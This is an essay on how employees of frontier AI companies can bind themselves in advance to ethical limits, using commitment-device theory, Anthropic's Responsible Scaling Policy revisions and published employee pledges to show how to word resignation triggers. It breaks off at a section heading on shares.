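# How employees of AI companies can commit themselves to ethical limits

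## Why an AI company employee would bind themselves in advance

Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI systems think the technology could do great harm. Some of them took the job to reduce that danger and meant to leave if the company began to act wrongly. An individual commitment is an attempt to make that intention more binding. The person decides in advance to take a stated action, usually resigning, if a stated condition is met. Some people keep the commitment on a private list, while others publish it, ask outsiders to judge whether they have kept it, or make it jointly with colleagues.

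Employees have reason to decide on their limits early because the decision tends to get harder. A hypothetical researcher joins a company firmly intending to quit if it starts releasing systems without proper testing. Four years later, the company cuts the testing period from six weeks to two to meet a product deadline. By now she holds shares that she would forfeit by leaving, and most of her friends work at the company. The testing period has also shrunk twice before, each time for a reason that seemed fair, and she never specified how short was too short. She will probably stay, and she may be right to, but she is in a poor position to judge.

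### Binding a later self

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a decision harder to reverse later or penalizes reversing it. The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him to the ship. *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with that passage, and Schelling spent much of his later career studying everyday cases like it.

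Schelling (1982) observed in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that some people ask for a hotel room without a television because they know they will want to watch the late movie. Someone who expects to want television normally books a room that has one, but these people want to defeat the preference they foresee.

Under the social theorist Jon Elster's strict definition, set out in Verbeek (2007), a person commits herself if she acts to remove at least one of her future options without adding any. Ulysses did this when he had himself tied to the mast. An employee rarely can, since she can hardly make it impossible for herself to keep turning up for work. A definition in *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economics, fits her case better. It says that a commitment device makes certain future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive".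 The penalty can be money or just embarrassment.

Schelling pointed out that the law enforces promises to other people but not promises to oneself, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. A researcher who has vowed to herself that she will resign can therefore release herself at any time. Much of the work of designing a personal commitment is finding a substitute for another person who could hold her to it.

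People bind themselves either to influence others or to control their own later behavior. An employee usually meets the second purpose first, but Schelling began with the first, in his work on bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled his early idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to plan for it. He later applied the same reasoning to cigarettes and alarm clocks. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, likewise separates strategic from non-strategic precommitment. In its wider sense, the term "commitment device" covers both purposes, but Bryan and colleagues reserve it for self-control and exclude anything done to influence others. Under their definition, buying an opera pass to become more cultured may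 count, but buying one to keep a husband from his football does not.

An employee who wants only to control her later self might need no more than a private written commitment, provided that it works on her. If she also wants to influence her managers, they must know about the commitment and believe that she would go through with it, or it gives them no reason to behave differently. The forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes why this second purpose might matter. A company could accept a serious risk of catastrophe for the sake of revenue even if virtually every employee would prefer otherwise, for instance because it hires people with convenient beliefs or because no single employee can change anything alone. The post offers a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. If the mechanism does operate, employees' private intentions to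 leave would do little to restrain the people in charge.

These purposes also favour different designs. An employee who wants to influence her employer has reason to make her commitment rigid, because a threat is less effective if everyone can see a way out of it. An employee who is worried about her own judgement may instead want room to correct a mistake.

### What wears an intention down

People are generally poor at keeping resolutions. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, in which 52 per cent were confident of success but only 12 per cent succeeded. They call the evidence light, and keeping to a diet is very different from resigning from a job. The evidence from AI companies themselves is mostly testimony, along with a few public episodes that allow more than one interpretation.

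One pressure is motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches the conclusion that suits her while feeling that she has simply weighed the evidence. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some of the people consulted warned against these jobs because colleagues might change an employee's mind in ways she would not endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of her views is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It also grants that colleagues may change her mind with good arguments, though the two kinds of change must feel much the same to her.

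If a company's conduct worsens in small steps, no single step looks like the moment to leave. OpenAI's history offers some support for this. According to 80,000 Hours, seven staff left in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly over differences about safety, and several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems, left in spring 2024 citing a lack of support. People with broadly similar worries about the same company therefore left about three years apart. The two groups faced different circumstances, so this is weak evidence about what anyone's limit was, but it suggests that the company's conduct did not make it obvious when to leave. A person's own job can also shift in small steps. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

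Events at OpenAI in autumn 2023 show how strong loyalty to colleagues can be. The nonprofit board that controlled the company voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and 80,000 Hours recounts that he resumed control after employees threatened to leave. Loyalty was not the only possible motive, since the staff also had money at stake and many may simply have thought the board was wrong. Still, they were ready to leave together in support of their chief executive and against the board that was supposed to check him. An employee who had planned to side with the board in such a crisis would have had to do it in front of everyone she worked with.

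Pay is the most tangible of the four. AI companies give part of it as shares, and employees who leave before a set date forfeit those that have not yet vested. 80,000 Hours reports that these "golden handcuffs" keep some people from leaving as soon as they think they should. According to an unsourced comment under the post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, shares make up about two-thirds of mid-level technical pay at the large companies. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving from a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He wrote that he would try to keep his spending and financial commitments at a level where he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was comfortable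 taking shares at all, given that his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

These pressures make the employee an unusual case of self-binding. In the traditional account, as Elster describes it, a person in a "cold" state makes a decision to forestall one they would make later in a "hot" state. Most of Schelling's easy cases also fit this pattern, because the later self is drunk, terrified or half asleep, and a friend has little difficulty deciding which self to obey. But the researcher after four years is calm, has reasons for her view, and knows far more about the company than she did when she joined. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc says he asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The shipmates can decide fairly easily because Circe has told them what the song does, but the researcher's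 friends have no similar guidance on whether her new opinions come from experience or from her interest in the share price.

### The parts of a commitment

In his 1982 lectures, Schelling imagined what it would take for the law to enforce a vow such as giving up smoking. The same requirements came up repeatedly, and they also hold for a vow to resign. The table applies them to the imaginary researcher.

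| Part | What it settles | The researcher's version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings the commitment into force | The company releases a model without completing the tests that its own published policy requires |
| Observer | Who notices, and tells her so | Two former colleagues, now employed elsewhere, who read the safety documents at each release |
| Promised action | What she will do, and by when | Resign within sixty days |
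| Cost of breaking it | What she loses by not acting | A sum of money held by a third party, and the good opinion of the two observers |
| Rule for changing it | How she may alter the terms | Both observers must agree, three months must pass, and no change counts once the trigger has occurred |

Schelling wanted "unambiguous tests", such as body weight or cigarette stains. Her trigger is also a hard one, meaning that others could check it. A trigger such as "the company stops taking safety seriously" would be soft, because it depends on her own judgement.

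The observer addresses a difficulty Schelling saw in enforcing any vow. A lender will complain if a borrower fails to repay, but nobody has a reason to complain if someone vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast and stays in bed. Similarly, nobody has a reason to object when a researcher quietly ignores her own limit, unless she has given somebody a reason to watch.

Schelling saw a problem with the obvious way to penalize oneself for breaking a commitment, which is to bet a friend that one will keep it. If the two are real friends, the bettor is mainly staking the friend's respect. If they aren't and the sum is large, the bettor will probably refuse to pay after losing, because nobody can enforce the bet. Handing the money to a third party beforehand could help. Schelling still found the pressure of bets within small groups of friends impressive, which is some encouragement to an employee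 who doesn't want to bet her savings.

The rule for changing the terms is the hardest part to write. It must allow some way out, but not one so easy that it undoes the commitment. Legislatures guard against rash decisions by requiring two readings of a bill, and registry offices do so by requiring a waiting period before a wedding. Schelling remarked that such delays mainly guard against impulses that pass before the wait is over. They do much less against a view that has shifted over four years and will be just as settled in three months. The researcher's version therefore also requires the consent of people who do not work at the company.

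Employees combine these parts in three main ways. A public pledge is a statement, under the person's own name, of what they will refuse to do or what would make them leave. Anyone who reads it may notice if they break it. An accountability board is a small group outside the employer that the person asks to judge whether they have kept the commitment. Agreed resignation conditions are a written list of events over which the person will leave, settled beforehand with someone else, such as colleagues who would leave over the same events. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* describes similar but more everyday techniques, including submitting to surveillance, letting somebody else hold the car keys, and ordering lunch in advance.

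### The case against binding oneself

Bryan and colleagues put the central objection as a puzzle about a runner. Before a ten-mile training session Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. Write B for the true benefit of running and C for its true cost. At the start she believes that the benefit exceeds the cost (B₀ > C₀). Once she is on the road she believes the opposite (B₁ < C₁), so without a contract she would walk. Bryan and colleagues show that the contract makes her better off only if two things are true:

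- the penalty is big enough to change her behaviour, that is, B₁ + 1,000 > C₁;
- her earlier belief was correct, that is, B > C.

If running now seems $1,500 worse than walking, the first condition fails, so she walks anyway and is $1,000 poorer. If the second condition fails, she runs ten miles that she shouldn't have run. Her choices alone cannot show whether Rachel was better informed at home or on the road. She may have forgotten at home how much running hurts, which she can feel in her legs once she is on the road.

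*When Commitment Fails*, by the economist Anett John, describes a possible case of the first failure in a field experiment in the Philippines. John randomly offered people on low incomes a savings account that required regular instalments, and they chose both the savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Average bank savings rose a great deal, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too weak to hold them to the plan. Missing an instalment is not much like failing to resign, but the warning still seems to apply to AI researchers, who could also choose a penalty that hurts but is too weak to hold them to their commitment.

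The second failure is more worrying for an employee, because she does learn things on the job. Suppose the researcher has promised to leave if her company weakens its safety policy, but when it does, she is working on protecting its models from theft. 80,000 Hours guesses that such work is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is overall. If she keeps her promise, she gives up a useful job because of a rule she made before she could have known she would have that job.

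Schelling also worried that someone who had her driving licence revoked at her own request might need to drive in an emergency. He noted that some people make vows to show off, or in a passing mood of martyrdom, and that the "wrong" self may be the one that acts first and binds the other. Coercion troubled him most. Once binding vows exist, others can demand them, and he named employers among those who might. For AI staff, the demand could as easily come from friends or fellow campaigners, and a pledge signed to please them would be a poor guide to what the signer will do.

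These objections count more against long, rigid lists than against commitment itself. An employee can reserve red lines, which oblige her to act if they are crossed, for the few cases where she can hardly imagine a good excuse. For the rest, she can draw yellow lines, which oblige her only to reconsider seriously. The objection that she will know more later is also weaker for some triggers than others. Four years inside a company may well improve her estimate of how much good she does there, but they do much less to improve her view of whether the company broke a written promise. Even so, the example of the security researcher shows that a clear trigger can fire at a bad moment, and anyone who binds herself accepts some chance of leaving when she should have stayed. How much of that risk is worth accepting depends on how much she distrusts her future self.

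### Being able to leave

Many people considering jobs at frontier AI companies read 80,000 Hours, whose overall verdict on working at one is "it's complicated". It thinks such a job is the best thing some people could do, but that other roles may be extremely harmful. It says anyone who takes a job should "actually be willing to leave" if they conclude that the work does harm, but it doesn't ask them to commit to this in advance. The advice is informed opinion that draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts, and nobody has tested whether people who follow it leave when they should. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

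Most of the practical guidance is about staying able to leave. An employee should avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it very hard to switch jobs, and should keep savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company. 80,000 Hours warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company succeeding. It considers people a better fit for these jobs if they are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Its top advice is to stay in close contact with others who are working to reduce the risks and can help with hard decisions.

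This advice deals directly with pay and loyalty, and the outside friends offer some protection against motivated reasoning. It does less to guard against small steps. 80,000 Hours tells employees to "constantly ask" themselves whether they would be able to leave, and to take action if their role changes for the worse, but it does not tell them to write down beforehand what would make them leave. An employee could follow all of the guidance, with two years' savings and many sceptical friends, and still not have decided whether to leave if the testing period drops from six weeks to two.

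## Choosing the limits and wording the triggers

An employee who wants to decide in advance what she will do about a shrinking testing period has to write something down. Her first attempt will probably resemble "I will leave if the company becomes reckless". That captures her worry, but she could work there for ten years without being sure whether the company had become reckless. Drafting mostly means revising such a sentence until she, and preferably somebody else too, can check whether its condition has been met.

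### From a harm to something she can see

A trigger is a sign of some harm, so an employee needs to decide which harm she has in mind. She might fear that someone will use the company's models to make a biological weapon, or that her managers will mislead the public about that danger. Either could happen without the other, and their signs differ. If she worries instead about her own contribution to a harm, she may be able to refuse a project rather than resign.

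AI companies have tried to write conditions of this kind for themselves, and employees can learn from these attempts when drafting their own. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out safeguards for more capable models, on if-then commitments. In announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave the example that if a model knew enough biology to help someone create dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. A personal commitment also consists of an event and a response. The employee can check the first by asking whether she could tell that the event had happened, and the second by asking whether she would know what to do the next morning if it had.

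Anthropic found the "if" half harder than it expected. In some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether the models had passed it. By early 2026 the models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such studies finish.

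An employee usually has less evidence than her company does. If she promises to leave when "we build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon", she may spend years unsure whether that has happened. The trigger therefore needs to specify whether she leaves when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to the employee who led the policy's rewrite, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A trigger worded as "nobody can rule out the danger" would have been met in May 2025, while one worded as "somebody has demonstrated the danger" would still not have been met the following February. One critic of the policy feared that a company with so much to gain from carrying on would stop only if the evidence was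 unequivocal. An employee with unvested shares has a similar but smaller incentive to carry on.

Employees can often see what a company does about a danger more easily than they can measure the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and maintaining a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for its safety work that it shares with all full-time employees and reports its progress on. Employees can check whether a report came out on time and whether the company dropped a goal. In March 2026 Anthropic also posted a revised procedure for reporting breaches of the policy, which lets employees ask informally about possible violations. An employee who suspects that her trigger has fired, but can't see enough to be sure, could start with an informal inquiry.

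Unwritten understandings make poor triggers. One forum participant recalls that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, sincerely believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the participant raised this with several employees, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment and was closer to the company's strategy at the time. The account is secondhand, and memories of such conversations differ. But a researcher who had joined because of that understanding, and made breaking it her red line, would have had no written policy to cite. She would do better to ask for one before accepting the job.

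### One employee's written conditions

AI company employees rarely describe their private conditions in public. An Anthropic employee did so in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He calls himself Zac there and is almost certainly Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose profile describes him as technical staff at Anthropic. He says he joined in 2021 and would quit if any of his written lines were crossed. He wrote some before joining and others when a topic came up. His line about the RSP must be one of the later ones, because the RSP dates from 2023.

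He gave four sample conditions. The table separates the part of each that other people could check from the part he has to judge himself.

| He would quit over | Others could check | He has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic being, in his view, net bad for the world | Nothing directly | All of it |
| Abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement | Whether the Trust still exists | Whether a replacement is good |
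| A severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it | What the policy requires and, sometimes, what the company did | Whether a breach was severe or wilful, and whether a statement misled people |
| Loss of trust in the integrity of the leadership | Nothing directly | All of it |

He calls some of his lines "hard" and others "soft", but does not say which of the four are which. The first and last are clearly soft. The other two begin with firm wording, but each then uses an adjective that leaves room for interpretation, so none of the published conditions is entirely hard. Some of those he kept back may be harder. He wrote that he was not comfortable giving a full or exact list, but did not explain why in the comment. Two plausible reasons are that managers who know exactly where a line is can go right up to it, and that an exact list might reveal confidential plans.

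Soft triggers are useful because nobody can list every way a company might go wrong. Their weakness is that a person whose standards have changed will apply the new ones. Hatfield-Dodds partly guards against this by stating in writing that he will not count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving or speaking out. Including donations is shrewd, because someone who has promised to give away much of her salary can tell herself that good causes need her to stay, which is a more respectable reason than wanting the money. An employee could add this rule to any soft trigger, although her pay could still influence her in ways she doesn't notice.

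Other forum users soon found gaps in the wording. One asked whether "severe or wilful" applied only to violating the policy or also to misleading the public about it. If it applied only to violations, any misleading statement, however minor or unintentional, would oblige him to quit. This user believed Anthropic had already let people be misled about the policy "somewhat willfully", so the answer could have decided whether the condition for quitting had already been met. Splitting the sentence in two would have removed the ambiguity.

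The same person raised a deeper problem with the condition about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold shares that entitle them to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. The Trust could survive without exercising meaningful oversight, and the questioner thought this was already the case. Hatfield-Dodds answered that the Trust had formal control of the board, that the company consulted the trustees about changes to the RSP, and that they received safety reports before the company released a model. The questioner accepted that the formal power existed but doubted that the trustees used it much.

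Neither could settle this from the condition as written, because an oversight body is unlikely to fail by being abolished. It could lose its influence while keeping its name and shares. The questioner then listed changes that would be reassuring, including a full-time trustee and a safety researcher who reported to the Trust and whom Anthropic could not fire. An employee who cares about the Trust's influence could turn one of these into a checkable condition with a date. For example, she could commit to reconsidering whether the Trust is a reason to stay if no trustee works full time by the end of next year.

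### When the company rewrites the policy

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, tested the condition about violating the policy. Anthropic had introduced the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes older wording under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes the old policy as committing Anthropic to pause.

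The new version no longer contains that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It describes the goals in its Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. It still makes some promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic clarified in a later update that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but employees cannot hold a company to a pause that is optional.

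Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds were ambiguous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the strongest security standard for models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

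The employee who led the rewriting was blunter about the timing. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and this employee saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. So the company changed the commitment when it could see that keeping it might soon become very difficult. The change may have been right on its merits, but a person with a private vow to resign would start looking for reasons to revise it at the same point.

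After the change, a forum participant asked Hatfield-Dodds why he did not regard it as a wilful violation. To the participant, following the proper procedure seemed irrelevant if the company was predictably going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. If this revision was not a violation even in spirit, the participant could not see what would be, short of concluding that Anthropic was bad for the world. The separate condition about the RSP would then add nothing.

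He replied that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions, and gave examples of what would count as a serious or wilful violation:

- going ahead with a model because it adds little to the existing risk, without the approval of the board and the Trust;
- breaking the promises about pausing and safety measures that apply when Anthropic is in the lead;
- knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report;
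- redacting too much from the reports that external reviewers receive;
- retaliating against someone who reports a breach.

He also denied that cost had driven the change. He thought version 3.0 was a better response to the situation, and he objected to version 2 because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes. He conceded that a bad revision might have crossed his lines about net harm or trust in the leadership, but said that this one had not.

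His examples make better triggers than the original adjectives, because most of them describe an event. An ordinary employee would still struggle to observe some of them, since only someone who has seen the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can say that the company redacted too much. The examples also partly support the questioner's worry, because two of the five concern Risk Reports, which Anthropic did not require until version 3.0, so the meaning of his condition has changed with the policy. The policy changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

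Whether the trigger failed depends on the harm he wanted it to prevent. If he was worried about a company secretly breaking its own rules, it worked as it should, because Anthropic changed the rules openly and gave its reasons. The blogger thezvi made a similar point in the company's favour in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that breaking a commitment officially now shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. But if the harm was a company training dangerous models without adequate safeguards, a trigger tied to the current policy misses the most likely route, in which the company relaxes the policy first. He had his soft conditions for that case and says he applied them. An outsider can't tell whether he judged well or had simply come to share his employer's view.

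Another participant focused on the second half of the condition, about misleading the public. This person guessed that most people had understood the policy to mean "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". If so, Anthropic had either let a large part of the public believe something false or broken an implied promise to keep the commitment. It could deny this only by arguing that the public had always understood the policy could change, or that no such promise existed.

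This complaint seems to deserve more weight than the one about violation, and some of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's side. The employee who led the rewriting said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But the employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled conversations in which Anthropic staff had definitely not described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive, but the stricter reading of the condition does not require intent, which is why the earlier question about the scope of "wilful" mattered.

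An employee can avoid most of this trouble by tying her trigger to a dated copy of the policy instead of whatever version is in force. She then has to decide separately what to do when the company changes the text.

### Leo Gao's pledge for safety staff

A person can also set limits on her own work without saying when she would resign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a four-part pledge for safety employees at the leading AI companies. He has never formally taken it but says he has roughly followed it for his five years at OpenAI. Some parts are much easier to check than others.

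The signer first promises not to work on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. The border between the two is disputed. Critics brought up reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards answers people prefer. Some researchers developed it as safety work, but it also made the models much more useful as products. One critic thought future safety techniques would have the same two effects, so anyone who strictly avoided capabilities work would contribute little to safety. Gao replied that his pledge would have barred him from directly improving that technique but allowed him to study how models exploit flaws in the measures used to train them. A prospective signer can learn far more from that reply than from the word "capabilities". A pledge against a single kind of product, such as the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous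 weapons, needs less of this explanation.

Next, the signer applies a soft trigger before taking on any project, including one that others call safety work: she declines it unless she judges it net positive. Gao thinks the average safety project at these companies is probably harmful and that picking good ones takes a lot of thought. One commenter proposed a stricter test, taking only projects close to the greatest good the signer could do, after subtracting any harm from advancing capabilities. Another preferred Gao's version because people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate the side effects, and a flat ban on capabilities work corrects for that bias. A third said the pledge could make the bias worse, because a signer who wants to keep her project has an extra reason to find it beneficial.

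In the third part, the signer acknowledges that capabilities work, or safety work in name only, may be an easier route to promotion and respect, and promises to resist those incentives. Nobody could check whether she had kept this promise, and she might not know herself, but it may help her recognise the pressure when it comes. She could make the promise firmer by recording, each time she changes project, what the move did for her pay and standing and whether she would have made it without those gains.

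The last part of the pledge, which Gao added later, commits the signer to keep in touch with people outside the leading AI companies whose views on safety she respects, and to let them criticise her reasons for her work. This part is the easiest to check, since she either had the conversations or didn't. It also partly makes up for the softer parts of the pledge, because she has to explain to someone with no stake in the company why her project is net positive. The people she consults can criticise her, but the pledge does not ask them to judge whether she has kept it.

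One participant objected to the whole idea because he or she thought that safety staff enable the companies' other work and should quit. An opponent answered that their replacements would be slightly less competent and much less worried about risk, which would make the company more careless. Gao's pledge does not settle that dispute. It is useful only to someone who has already decided that some jobs at these companies are worth doing, and it sets no condition for reconsidering that decision, so a signer could decline one harmful project after another while the company grew steadily worse.

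One commenter, criticising a rival proposal to offset harmful work with donations, listed three purposes a pledge might serve: countering the gradual acceptance of bad conduct, showing others that the signer is trustworthy, and making it easier to resist pressure at work. These purposes are also a fair test of Gao's pledge. Its ban on capabilities work serves all three if the signer gives examples of what the ban covers. The promise to choose net-positive projects does little for any of them, because an employee who has absorbed her company's outlook will sincerely think her projects are net-positive.

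### Yellow lines, review dates and changes of mind

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether anyone should work at the leading AI companies, one participant suggested that employees publicly commit to yellow and red lines. The suggestion rested on the hypotheses that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. The participant offered no evidence that such lines work and was open to the possibility that nothing does.

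Yellow lines suit events that are worrying but may have innocent explanations. Examples include a change to the company's safety policy, since the new version may be better, and a danger that has not been demonstrated but cannot be ruled out. The early capability tests under the RSP were similarly designed to turn positive before a model became dangerous, so that the company would stop and reassess in time.

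An employee who promises to "reconsider seriously" may still spend an uncomfortable weekend thinking and then change nothing. She could instead promise to answer a set question in writing by a set date and send the answer to someone outside the company. "Would I take this job today, knowing what I know now?" is a reasonable question because the years she has already spent there don't count as a reason to stay. She could also decide that three crossed yellow lines within two years count as a crossed red line, which would deal with the steadily shrinking testing period. The number three is arbitrary, but she would at least choose it before knowing which events it will apply to.

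An employee cannot write some of her limits yet. Anthropic defined the early safety levels of its original policy in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more, but it restructured the policy before doing so. An employee may likewise have no useful idea today of what her company should do about systems that carry out most of its research. She can write a rough yellow line for such systems and set a date for replacing it. It is also sensible to add conditions as topics arise, as Hatfield-Dodds did. Otherwise, a yearly review is probably enough, with an extra one when she changes jobs or the company revises its policy.

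When an employee reviews her limits, she will sometimes want to loosen a condition, and she may be right. The employee who led the rewriting of the RSP argued that a good policy should be well protected against poor reasons for changing it, but that revision itself should not be difficult. That is a sound aim, but people with bad reasons usually believe they are good ones, so the rules have to depend on something other than how convincing a reason feels.

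Anthropic has one such rule for its Roadmap. It says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to achieve them. It also commits to keeping past Roadmaps available so that readers can compare them. The word "strive" gives Anthropic a lot of discretion, and an individual can be stricter. She could keep a dated copy of every old version and write down the reason for each change before making it. She needs no further safeguard when tightening a condition, since she has reason to distrust only the changes that loosen one.

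The history of the RSP also shows why it isn't enough to forbid changes after the trigger has occurred. Anthropic revised its policy before reaching the higher thresholds, when it could already see them coming. Similarly, an employee who hears in March that the company plans to drop a test in June could loosen her condition in April without breaking the rule. Delaying when changes take effect mostly prevents this. If the old wording still applies to anything that happens in the twelve months after a change, she can correct a real mistake but can't easily escape an event she already expects.

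An employee should write any exceptions into her commitment from the start. The discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a suggested escape clause that would let companies abandon their commitments if a rival that had made none was close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had proposed that a company using such a clause should say so explicitly to its staff, its board and the authorities. An employee might want an exception if, for instance, leaving would abandon security work that nobody else could take over. She could allow herself one three-month postponement, provided she tells her observers she is using it. An exception that she thinks of only after the trigger fires should not count.

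### One trigger in three drafts

The hypothetical researcher whose testing period shrank might begin with "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously". She has to choose a harm and find a visible sign of it. Her main fear is that the company will release a dangerous model because nobody looked properly, which gives her, as a first draft, the trigger from the earlier table:

> I will resign if the company releases a model without completing the tests that its own published policy requires.

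This is a hard trigger, but the company controls what it means. If the company rewrites the policy to require fewer tests, it can release the model after doing less and the trigger will not fire. The second draft fixes the text and adds a deadline:

> I will resign within sixty days if the company releases a model to the public without completing the safety tests listed in its 1 March policy, even if it later changes that policy. I have kept a copy of the 1 March version.

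Rewriting the policy no longer helps the company, but now the researcher would have to resign if it replaced an outdated test with a better one. The draft also says nothing about how long the tests should take, which is where her trouble started. In the third draft she leaves room for better tests, moves the doubtful cases to a yellow line and says how she may change the terms:

> **Red line.** I will resign within sixty days if the company releases a model to the public without completing the safety tests in its policy of 1 March, or replacements that both my observers accept as at least as demanding. Later changes to the policy make no difference. **Yellow line.** If the company drops or weakens one of those tests, allows less than four weeks for them, or will not tell me whether it completed them, I will write to both observers within thirty days to say whether I would take this job today.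 I will not count my pay, shares or planned donations as reasons to stay. **Changes.** I will review these terms every January and may tighten them at any time. I may loosen them only if both observers agree, and the old wording will still apply to anything that happens in the following twelve months.

When the company cuts the testing period from six weeks to two, she has thirty days to explain in writing why she would still take the job, but she does not have to resign. A company that ran every test for the full four weeks and then ignored the results would cross neither line, so she also needs a red line for releasing a model that failed its tests.

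## Lowering the cost of leaving: pay, contracts and the law

With a carefully worded trigger, the hypothetical researcher will know when she has promised to resign, but she may still stay if she would lose too much by leaving. How much she would lose depends partly on how she lives and partly on her contract, her visa and the law. She can reduce some of these losses years before any trigger is met.

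### A simple model

Suppose the trigger has fired. Write V for the value, in dollars, of everything the researcher would lose by leaving. If she stays, she avoids that loss but breaks her commitment. Breaking it costs her k in conscience, meaning the sum of money that would just make up for having gone back on her word. Other people may also notice. They do so with probability q, and she then loses R, which covers her reputation, some friendships and any money she has staked. The commitment holds when

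k + qR ≥ V.

The figures below are invented. They assume that k is $500,000 and R is $400,000.

| Her situation | q | Cost of staying (k + qR) | Cost of leaving (V) | Does she leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private list that a few friends know about | 0.3 | $620,000 | $1,500,000 | No |
| Observers who check every release | 0.8 | $820,000 | $1,500,000 | No |
| A private list, but leaving costs less | 0.3 | $620,000 | $700,000 | No |
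| Observers, and leaving costs less | 0.8 | $820,000 | $700,000 | Yes |

While leaving costs her $1.5 million, better observers can't make this commitment hold, because staying would cost her only $900,000 even if they were certain to notice. If q, the chance that they notice, were 0.8, she would have to lose $1.25 million in reputation and stakes before leaving made sense, and few people's reputations are worth that much to them. If V, the cost of leaving, falls to $700,000, the commitment holds as long as q is at least 0.5.

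The model's biggest simplification is treating k as fixed. An employee who wants to stay can persuade herself that the trigger has not fired, and then staying does not trouble her conscience. A hard trigger makes this more difficult, so the wording of a commitment also affects the calculation. The terms also affect each other. A public pledge raises q, but it could also raise V if future employers are wary of someone who has publicly threatened to quit. Finally, a loss of $1.5 million matters less to someone with $10 million in the bank than to someone with a mortgage.

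The model also leaves out whether she ought to leave. A large enough penalty for staying would push out the security researcher whose work is worth continuing, along with the people who should go. Cutting V does less damage if the commitment is mistaken, because it makes leaving easier without punishing anyone for staying. So it seems sensible to start by cutting V and add penalties only if they are still needed.

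### How shares tie people to a company

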